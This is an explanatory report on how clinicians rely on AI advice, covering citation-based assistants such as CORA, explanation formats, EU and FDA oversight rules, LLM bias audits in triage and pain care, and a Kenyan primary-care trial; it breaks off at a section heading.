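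A course on how LLMs work also doesn't teach doctors what they most need to learn, which is where their own judgement fails. Feedback might teach this, and Jackson and colleagues call for research on the effects of giving clinicians feedback about their decisions with AI. For instance, a hospital could show doctors which recommendations they had rejected and how the patients' diagnoses turned out. None of the 45 studies tried giving such feedback, and only two took place in real clinics.

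### Automation bias in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Developers must also enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still did worse with wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for putting the duty on developers and largely neglecting the setting in which people use a system. Any on-screen warning could fail if a hospital gives a doctor two minutes per patient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this criticism, noting that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable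 for the outcome.

Amendments to the Act in July 2026 kept a separate duty concerning staff's understanding of AI, but softened it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), companies that make or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not ensure that anyone reaches a particular level.

The amendments also delayed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. Cooley places medical devices in the later group. The requirements could also shrink before then, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the Commission may limit how the Act applies where other laws, including those on medical devices, already contain similar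 rules for AI.

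## Citations and visible reasoning as aids to judgment

Physicians often have little to help them judge a single recommendation from an AI. Some developers show the sources behind an answer, so that a doctor can check it against a guideline. Others show the steps the AI took to reach the answer. Chanda and colleagues test citations most directly in their dermatology study, because they recorded physicians' answers before and after showing them an AI's advice and asked whether the physicians thought the AI's sources supported that advice.

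### How CORA finds and cites sources

An ordinary LLM answers from what it absorbed in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a library and gives the model relevant passages along with the question. CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which Chanda and colleagues built for dermatology, also checks whether those passages are sufficient. It works in five steps:

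1. A language model chooses which parts of the library to search, and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. The system fetches the 50 passages closest in meaning to the query.
3. The model judges whether they contain enough to answer the question. If not, it states what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.
4. A ranking program keeps the ten best passages.
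5. A second language model answers from those passages and lists the ones it used.

For the physicians' questions, the library held 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook. The researchers collected 4,855 exam-style questions but tested physicians only on questions from the 45.5% for which CORA rated the library's passages sufficient. At work, doctors would also ask questions that the library covers poorly.

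The list of passages in step 5 does not show what produced the answer. Llama-4 Scout, the model that wrote CORA's answers for the physicians, scored only 1.4 percentage points lower on such questions without any passages, so it could have answered most of them from memory and then cited passages that seemed to fit. Retrieval helped more with case reports published after the model's training, raising accuracy from 51.3% to 62.2%.

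### What physicians did with CORA's answers

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries took part in the study, most with at least four years' experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After giving an answer alone, the physician saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's choice, then kept or changed the original answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

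When physicians reconsidered their answers with CORA, their accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the improvement may have come from simply thinking again, which the study couldn't rule out because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where doing so would have corrected a mistake, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 64.3%. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 64.6%. They therefore did not simply defer to CORA, but they made the wrong choice in over a third of each group of cases.

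Only 17 of the 23 lost answers came from wrong advice. In the other six, CORA's advice matched the physician's right answer, but the physician changed the answer anyway. A cited passage may have raised a doubt, or the physician may have misread the options.

### How much physicians lost by rejecting good advice

The published counts also reveal how often CORA itself was right. Physicians were right at first in 521 decisions, and CORA was wrong in 48 of those, so both were right in 473. CORA was also right in 171 decisions where the physician was wrong:

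$$\text{CORA's accuracy} = \frac{473 + 171}{736} = \frac{644}{736} = 87.5\%$$

This figure is a calculation from the study's counts. The table uses the same counts to compare what physicians did with three simple alternatives.

| Way of using CORA | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 521 | 70.8% |
| What the physicians did | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always adopt its answer | 644 | 87.5% |
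| Follow it only when it is right | 692 | 94.0% |

Physicians rejected 61 of CORA's correct suggestions and followed 17 wrong ones, so they lost more than three times as many right answers through under-reliance as through over-reliance. They would have scored about five points higher if they had followed every suggestion.

That does not mean a dermatologist should copy CORA in a clinic. In this study, the physicians and CORA had the same written facts, whereas a doctor at work has also examined the patient. Always copying CORA would have lost the 31 right answers that physicians kept when CORA disagreed, and some errors do far more harm than others. The physicians also got no feedback, so they could not know how accurate CORA was. Still, with GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, CORA scored 93.0% on the larger set of questions, which would leave fewer suggestions worth rejecting.

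### When a citation seemed to support the answer

The physicians' willingness to change their minds depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | Supporting citation seen | None seen |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician switched to its answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

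When physicians saw no support, they almost always resisted wrong advice but also rejected two-thirds of the right advice. When they saw support, they accepted most of the right advice but gave up 15 of 23 correct answers.

Chanda and colleagues suspect that physicians mistook relevant passages for proof. A passage may concern the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. For example, a guideline that recommends a cream for rosacea with pimples doesn't establish that the cream will help a patient whose rosacea causes only redness. A doctor who sees "rosacea" and the name of the cream could easily miss the difference.

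Physicians were nevertheless right to treat apparent support as a good sign. The table covers 219 decisions in which either CORA or the physician was right, but not both. CORA was right in 84% of those with apparent support and 67% of those without. Even without apparent support from its citations, then, CORA was right twice as often as the physician.

If the physicians had followed CORA whenever they saw support in its citations and kept their own answer otherwise, they would have got 146 of the 219 right, barely more than the 141 they actually got. Following CORA every time would have given 171 right answers. A weak citation was therefore a poor reason to reject an answer, perhaps because CORA often gave correct answers with poor citations.

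The study doesn't establish that apparent support caused physicians to switch. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer plausible may have judged the passages more generously than those who were sure it was wrong. The researchers told physicians to judge support separately from correctness, but people can't always do this.

The 92.0% and 34.8% come from different sets of decisions, with only 25 in the first and 23 in the second, so they don't show the same physicians becoming less resistant when they saw a citation. The 95% intervals (79.2% to 100% and 17.2% to 52.6%) don't overlap, so there is probably a real difference, but its size is very uncertain.

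No one saw CORA's answers without citations either, so physicians might have followed its wrong answers just as often, or more often, with no sources attached. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would test this. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, and would also show answers with no passages.

### Literature searches and the timing of advice

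*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes another assistant, PULSE, which looks for evidence in a different order. PULSE first proposes several diagnoses, then searches the medical database PubMed for papers on each and revises its list. The search can turn up evidence against a diagnosis. But PubMed has papers on almost any disease, so PULSE can also find genuine literature about a diagnosis that is wrong for the patient.

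Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormone-related cases alone and then reconsidered them with PULSE's output. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, but sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis. These percentages can't be compared with CORA's RAIR because they include cases in which PULSE was also wrong, and PULSE's main diagnosis was right only 57% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also gave PULSE's output to three other specialists from the start of each case. These specialists were about as accurate as those who saw it after making their own diagnosis, but, surprisingly, their results followed PULSE's much less closely (correlations of 0.29 to 0.60, against 0.72 to 0.88). This suggests that asking doctors for their own diagnosis first may not be enough to keep them from converging on the AI's, although with so few specialists, the difference could reflect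 who was in each group.

### Why citations can raise trust without being checked

Physicians like answers with sources. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that links its statements to guideline passages. They preferred UroBot for accuracy, verifiability and trust. Their preference may have been well founded, since they rated 73% of UroBot's recommendations correct, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Outdated or nonexistent sources made up 28% of ChatGPT's citations.

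Retrieval can make invented sources much less common. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports that retrieval raised the rate of citations traceable to a real retrieved source from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. But a real source may not support the answer, and that is harder to notice than a source that doesn't exist.

Physicians may also be satisfied with an answer regardless of its sources. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had five physicians at an Israeli hospital ask GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot that cites literature, about real treatment dilemmas. The physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the citations. This is weak evidence that they ignored the citations, because most of the citations were relevant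 and so varied too little to show a clear correlation.

The number of citations is a more obvious obstacle. In the part of that study where physicians did not know who had written each answer, 75 LLM answers cited 1,091 sources, about 15 each, which is more than a doctor with a patient waiting will read. To limit participants' reading, Chanda and colleagues excluded questions for which CORA cited more than five passages. They also required participants to rate every remaining passage, so doctors in a clinic would probably check less than the participants did.

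Breaking an answer into pieces might make it easier to check. Adams, Marx and colleagues tested "atomic fact-checking", which splits a treatment recommendation into individual claims and links each to a guideline. In a randomised trial, 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of trust, and the method had a large effect on trust. A clinician could use such links to find the one false claim in an otherwise sound recommendation, but the ratings don't show whether clinicians did so.

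### Visible tool use

Some assistants also show their reasoning. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of OpenAI's o3 that could search the literature, examine parts of an image and run clinical calculators, with each step visible to the user. In 315 cases involving medical images, three physicians compared its reasoning with that of the same model without tools.

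In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma has a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it first chose adenosine too, but then flagged the asthma, searched for guidance, found a warning that adenosine can tighten the airways, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician who reads these steps can check the patient's history and the guideline instead of relying on the final answer alone.

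The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools in 265 of the 315 cases (84%). The reason they noted most often was that it cited literature or guidelines. They most often rejected it because the model repeated itself without making progress or misapplied what it had found. Longer reasoning is therefore not always easier to check.

The physicians did not know which model had produced which reasoning, but they could probably recognise the reasoning that was full of searches. They could also reject both, so they did not necessarily prefer the version without tools in the other 16% of cases.

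### Why rankings are a weak measure of reliance

To measure reliance, Yan and colleagues had physicians rank the final answers of o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o. They counted a first-place ranking as trust and any lower ranking as a lack of trust. Physicians ranked o3 with tools first in 154 cases, and it was wrong in 49 of them. They report over-reliance of 23.9% because they divide the 49 by all of that model's wrong answers, not by its 154 first-place rankings.

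But physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, even if all three were bad. The reported figures imply that o3 was right in about 110 cases with tools and about 70 without them, so both versions were wrong in at least 135 of the 315 cases. A physician who would have followed neither version might still have ranked one of them first, and the study would have counted this as over-reliance.

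The same rule exaggerates under-reliance. If two models give the same right answer, only one can come first, and the other counts as a correct answer that the physician distrusted. This probably explains much of why the study found that physicians distrusted 53% of the correct answers from o3 without tools, but under 5% of those from o3 with tools.

The ranking also does not record what the physician would have decided alone, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated from it. A physician who ranks a wrong answer first may even plan to ignore all three.

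Rankings are better for finding out which model physicians consider more capable. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used scores and rankings from 37 physicians for this purpose. Physicians considered models with higher benchmark scores more capable, but the difference they perceived shrank as scores rose, so they may find it hard to notice when one strong model is better than another.

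In Yan and colleagues' data, physicians ranked o3 with tools first in about 95% of the cases where it was right and 24% of those where it was wrong, so they could often recognise a good answer. However, they had two other answers to compare it with, and a doctor who consults one assistant usually has no other answer for comparison.

The models are also old. Yan and colleagues collected the answers in June 2025 and say they chose o3 because newer models hide the details of their tool use. If developers keep hiding these details, physicians will not be able to check them, however useful they might be.

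### Explanation formats in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

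The table compares the formats. The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct.

| Format | GPT-4's main diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

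Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, but radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the diagnosis alone.

The reasoning format also made GPT-4 more accurate. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis, but GPT-4's own diagnoses were five points more accurate with that format. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally correct in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant benefit. They point out that this removes the cases where AI made the most difference, and radiologists still did better with the reasoning in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. It is therefore unclear from this experiment how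 much the reasoning improved radiologists' judgement.

Radiologists also showed little sign of examining the reasoning closely. They followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning was flawed and 91% of the time when it was sound. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the image and paid little attention to the explanation.

Doctors shown the list of five diagnoses did worst when the advice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. But GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the diagnosis alone and four with the reasoning. Doctors may have done worse with the list because the extra cases had more tempting wrong answers.

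### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check an AI's recommendation can determine whether the FDA regulates the software. A 2016 law exempts some software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions. The fourth requires that the software be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient.

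The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this test. The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, and is not binding. The FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is meant for
- the information it needs about a patient, and why
- a plain-language account of how it works, what data it draws on, and how it performed in validation studies
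- the facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including any that are missing

Citations cover only part of this. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks cancer drugs using published trials. The doctor gets the full reports, a summary of each trial's strength, and a note of which trials best match the patient. CORA's physicians saw passages without source titles, which the researchers had removed so that a famous textbook's name would not sway them. A commercial product could easily include the titles, but it would also have to explain how the passages apply to the patient.

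Software that analyses medical images is a device however well its output is explained, so a product that read scans as GPT-4 did in the radiology experiment would not be exempt. The same is true of software that advises patients or caregivers, although the FDA does not enforce its device requirements for all such software.

The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Software for urgent decisions fails the test, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasons and are more prone to automation bias. National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could cover many healthcare settings. But doctors can also lack time when a decision isn't urgent. The specialists in the Chinese trial of PreA spent about 15 seconds on its report before an ordinary consultation.

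The test is meant to keep clinicians from relying primarily on the software, and Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that citations serve this purpose unevenly. Physicians who started with the right answer nearly always kept it when they judged the sources unsupportive, but usually gave it up when they judged them supportive, even though they had just read and rated each passage. Those passages looked like the basis for the recommendation, but if the model had answered from memory, the physicians had not reviewed its real basis.

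Information about a model's quality may reassure physicians more than it helps them judge the model. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians saw a machine-learning model's predictions for invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with information about the model's quality. They rated the model as more reliable after seeing this information, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about.

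The legal standard depends on what software is intended to do, so a developer could meet it without proving that clinicians catch mistakes. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations in practice. Such a test should include the assistant's own wrong answers, with the citations it gave for them, and measure how often clinicians who were initially right stay right. In Chanda and colleagues' study, they stayed right in 31 of 48 cases. The guidance sets no minimum for this measure.

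## Biased advice and unequal reasons for distrust

When a tool is biased, two patients with the same illness can have unequal reasons to distrust it, and neither may know it.

### Heatmaps that failed to expose biased models

Before LLMs were common in hospitals, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice that an image model was biased, in a study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

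In one study, clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen, had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see each prediction with a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the prediction.

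Three of the six AI cases had systematically biased predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
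| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the accurate models raised it, and the heatmaps made little difference. Without heatmaps, the biased models lowered accuracy mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have.

The researchers made the biased models' heatmaps easy to doubt by highlighting areas unrelated to the disease, such as low-density bones in patients over 80. But a heatmap shows which areas influenced a model's prediction, not why. To discover the bias, a clinician had to work out that low bone density indicates a patient's age and that the model was using age as a sign of pneumonia. Noticing that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia would have been enough to doubt the prediction, but Jabbour points out that clinicians must first understand what a heatmap shows. The predictions could also look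 reasonable, since many 80-year-olds who struggle to breathe do have pneumonia.

Hiding the wrong predictions works better, but clinicians still do worse than they would without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat similar patients. Where the model was wrong, some clinicians saw its prediction and others saw the message "the model defers to you". Treatment decisions were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% with the wrong prediction on screen, and 55% with the message. However, clinicians who saw the message failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the disease. The researchers also knew the correct diagnoses, so they could choose which predictions to hide,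 while a hospital would have to guess which ones were wrong.

### Changing the patient but not the illness

Jabbour's team built bias into its models, but LLMs can pick up bias from their training text without anyone intending it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine LLMs for bias on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them from real patients. They wrote 32 versions of each case with identical clinical facts. Thirty-one versions gave the patient a social or demographic identity, and one gave none. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

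TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

Bias sometimes led the models to recommend more care. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. Unnecessary procedures can injure patients, and unnecessary psychiatric referrals can make them feel that nobody believes their symptoms.

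A label can also be medically relevant. A doctor might sensibly admit a homeless patient with an infected wound because the patient has nowhere clean to recover. It is much harder to justify a psychiatric assessment for a gay man with a broken wrist. An audit that covers a wider range of labels therefore requires more judgments about which differences in advice are wrong.

### Whether newer models are fairer

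In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 of these emergency cases and found it no better than GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups.

A November 2026 test of pain care is more encouraging. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models short cases about White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, while others only implied them, mainly through a name. Testing both matters because developers train models to be careful about race, and a model might treat "a Black woman" more carefully than "Lakisha Washington".

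None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by clinicians, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 on a 0-to-10 scale. The opioid results were less precise, so a difference of several percentage points could have gone undetected. When the researchers corrected for fewer tests at a time, six differences remained significant, all of them higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

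The same two researchers found clear bias in another task. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the patient's gender in more than 9,000 emergency cases based on real hospital records and asked five models how urgent each version was. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently, it gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. Gemini-3-Flash also gave women the less urgent rating more often, by 1.34 to 1. Two models were close to even, and one gave men the less urgent rating slightly more often.

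Other tests ask a model to invent patients with a disease, to see which groups it associates with that disease. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4 overrepresented men for 14 of 15 heart and circulation conditions. For heart failure, 90% of the invented patients were men, compared with about half in reality. GPT-4o overrepresented men for 11 of the conditions and women for the other four. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* found that the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still misrepresented the racial make-up of patients with most diseases. These distortions matter if they lead a model to overlook heart failure in a woman, but a model could invent unrealistic patients and still diagnose real ones fairly.

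The evidence on whether the gaps have narrowed is therefore mixed. Recent models show little racial bias in pain ratings, but some still underrate women's emergencies. The pain test also did not include income, housing or sexual orientation, which produced some of the largest differences in Omar's study. None of these tests included the most capable models of late 2026.

### Why a single doctor can rarely see bias

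A doctor who suspected an LLM of bias could enter the same case twice, changing only the patient's sex. But a different answer would prove little, because LLMs sometimes change their answers even when the case is identical. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by running the same invented cases repeatedly. Depending on the model, decisions differed in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs of runs.

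They also show why counting changed answers is a poor way to find bias:

$$\text{pairs that differ} = \text{pairs that differ by chance} + (\text{difference in probability})^2$$

Suppose a model recommends intensive care in 50% of runs when the patient is a man and 40% when the patient is a woman. In 100 pairs of runs, each with one man and one woman, the two answers will differ about 50 times. They would differ about 49 times by chance alone, so the ten-point bias adds only about one difference.

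The direction of the changes is more revealing. On average, the assistant will recommend intensive care for only the man in 30 of 100 pairs and for only the woman in 20. That difference could be due to chance, but a split of 300 to 200 in 1,000 pairs is very unlikely to be. A doctor sees one answer about one patient, but an auditor can run 1,000 pairs in an afternoon.

This is a problem for studies that report only how many answers changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) found that adding a patient's race and sex changed 20.3% of six models' answers to exam questions, but some of those answers might have changed anyway. The method also sometimes put a description of a 45-year-old at the start of a question about a newborn, which could confuse even a fair model.

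Bias can be even harder to see in diagnostic tools. The invented example below has two groups of 1,000 patients, with 100 ill people in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and correctly identified | 90 | 60 |
| Ill but missed | 10 | 40 |
| Healthy but flagged as ill | 90 | 60 |
| Healthy and correctly cleared | 810 | 840 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **90%** | **90%** |

The tool misses 10% of the ill people in group A and 40% in group B, but its overall accuracy is the same in both. A doctor who orders further tests for every patient it flags won't notice the difference either, because half of the flagged patients in each group turn out to be ill.

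Among the patients the tool clears, about 1% of those in group A are ill, compared with 4.5% in group B. To notice this, a doctor would have to find out what happened to hundreds of people sent home, some of whom will have gone to another hospital when they got worse. An auditor with everyone's final diagnosis could find it by comparing the two rates.

In this example, patients in group B have much more reason than those in group A to distrust the tool and ask for another test when it classifies them as healthy, but no more reason to doubt it when it classifies them as ill.

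Auditors therefore need to report missed illness and false alarms separately, as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does for urgency ratings that are too low or too high. They also need more than one measure, because a reassuring result on one can hide bias. In Young and Matthews' triage audit, DeepSeek's ratings corresponded to hospital admissions about equally well for men and women, but it more often gave the woman the less urgent rating when the cases were otherwise identical.

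### Who distrusts medical AI

In a mid-2023 survey of 2,039 US adults, described by Medical Economics (2025), people who had experienced discrimination in healthcare were less likely to trust AI in healthcare. Women were also less likely than men to trust their health system to use AI responsibly. Knowledge of AI and health literacy made no significant difference.

Race does not have a consistent effect on whether people choose AI. In a University of Arizona study reported by HealthITAnalytics, Black participants were less likely than white participants to choose AI, but Native American participants were more likely to. American medicine has a long history of mistreating both groups, so that history alone can't explain the difference.

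Bad treatment could make people trust AI less or more. Someone whose doctor dismissed their pain might distrust any software the same hospital buys. Or they might prefer software because it isn't the doctor, like the patients who found a chatbot less judgmental than a person. A survey about "AI in healthcare" combines these two reactions, and its average can hide both.

Preferring the software to a doctor may be reasonable. Young and Matthews describe a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. In their own test of LLMs, pain ratings differed between women and men, but in no consistent direction. A woman who has had her pain dismissed might get a fairer assessment from some of these models than from some doctors, although nobody has compared the two on the same patients.

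Low-income patients have their own reason to distrust AI, because the models in Omar's study more often recommended no further tests for them. But audits like this don't measure how people feel about a tool. Poorer patients may distrust AI no more than richer ones do, since few people of any income will have heard of the audit.

### Distrust of the tool and distrust of its owner

The 2023 survey also found that people who trusted their health system more were more likely to believe it would protect them from harm by AI. That makes sense, because respondents were judging what a health system would do with AI, and knowing how a language model works doesn't show a patient whether their hospital will act responsibly. Such knowledge may still help people judge the tool itself.

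People can also distrust the company that made the tool. Wolters Kluwer's *Do patients trust AI in healthcare enough to use it?* reports a survey in which fewer than one in four patients trusted AI health assistants from a major technology company, while 81% expected their health system to have explicitly approved any AI their doctor used for clinical decisions. Wolters Kluwer sells medical information software to hospitals, so it benefits if patients prefer tools that hospitals have approved.

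These kinds of distrust need different responses. A patient who fears that a skin tool will miss melanoma on dark skin needs to know how often that happens, but the tool's accuracy won't reassure a patient who fears that the hospital will use AI to justify shorter appointments. A hospital that treats both patients as misinformed about AI won't address either concern.

A survey could separate distrust of the institution from distrust of the tool's performance by describing the same tool, with the same error rates, to all respondents and varying only who runs it. If trust changed with the operator, it would depend at least partly on the institution. Separately varying the error rates for people like the respondent would show how much respondents cared about the tool's performance.

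### Data, published results and audits

Bracic and colleagues found that representative training data makes patients more willing to choose an AI visit. Such data can also help when a tool was trained on too few patients of some kinds, but not when the records themselves are biased. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers who worked with Jabbour, gives the example of records from doctors who underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model could learn from these records that women are at lower risk, and adding more records from the same doctors would only reinforce the error.

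The developer can also choose the wrong thing to predict. Young and Matthews note in their triage audit that one widely used algorithm estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their care, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Using cost to measure illness would have been a mistake even with data on every patient in the country.

Developers could publish results for each group of patients, including how often the tool missed illness. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends asking whether a study included patients like one's own, and who is harmed when the model is wrong. But results for small groups can be very uncertain. If a tool misses two of the 20 ill patients in a group, its true miss rate for that group could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. Developers should publish the number of patients along with the percentage, so that readers don't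 conclude a tool is fair when there is too little data to tell.

Outside auditors can look for problems that a developer has missed or would rather not publish. They should test the exact model and settings that a hospital uses. In Young and Matthews' pain test, models recommended the high opioid dose for the same White male patients in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model, so the choice of model could affect a patient's treatment far more than their race did. Auditors should also test messages in patients' own words, not just doctors' summaries with "man" changed to "woman", because *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models become less accurate when patients speak for themselves.

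Once an audit has found bias, removing the patient's details can reduce it. In the triage audit, removing name, age and gender cut the share of Gemini's ratings that changed with gender from 11.7% to 0.5%, and DeepSeek no longer favoured men. Part of DeepSeek's bias returned when the researchers left age in. But hiding age removes information that matters clinically, since chest pain means something different at 25 than at 75. Instructing the model to avoid bias keeps that information but is less reliable. According to UCSF, prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases with GPT-4o.

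An audit of an AI tool can't settle whether a hospital or company deserves trust, and patients who distrust the hospital have little reason to believe an audit that the hospital pays for and summarises. They might believe one run by an independent body that lets patient groups choose what to test and publishes the results even if they are unfavourable. If that audit found that the tool works equally well for everyone, those patients would have one less reason for distrust, though perhaps not the most important one.

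## Advice that interrupts only when needed: AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, an assistant for primary care clinics in Nairobi, checks a clinician's notes throughout each visit but interrupts only when it detects a serious problem. In a large randomised trial, it improved clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, but made no significant difference to how patients fared.

### A trial with almost 10,000 patients

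In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda Health clinics to use the same medical record software with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51 officers). AI Consult ran on GPT-4o. Clinical officers train for three years and often see patients without a doctor. Those in the study saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

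The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others.

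The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was ambitious. They estimated that the plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is quite possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Epocrates that turning better decisions into measurable benefits for patients is "much more challenging", particularly in everyday primary care.

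Kenyan family physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so part of the improvement may come from better-written records rather than better care. The two groups did not clearly differ in how well they prescribed antibiotics for fever or how often they diagnosed high blood pressure.

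### When the tool interrupts

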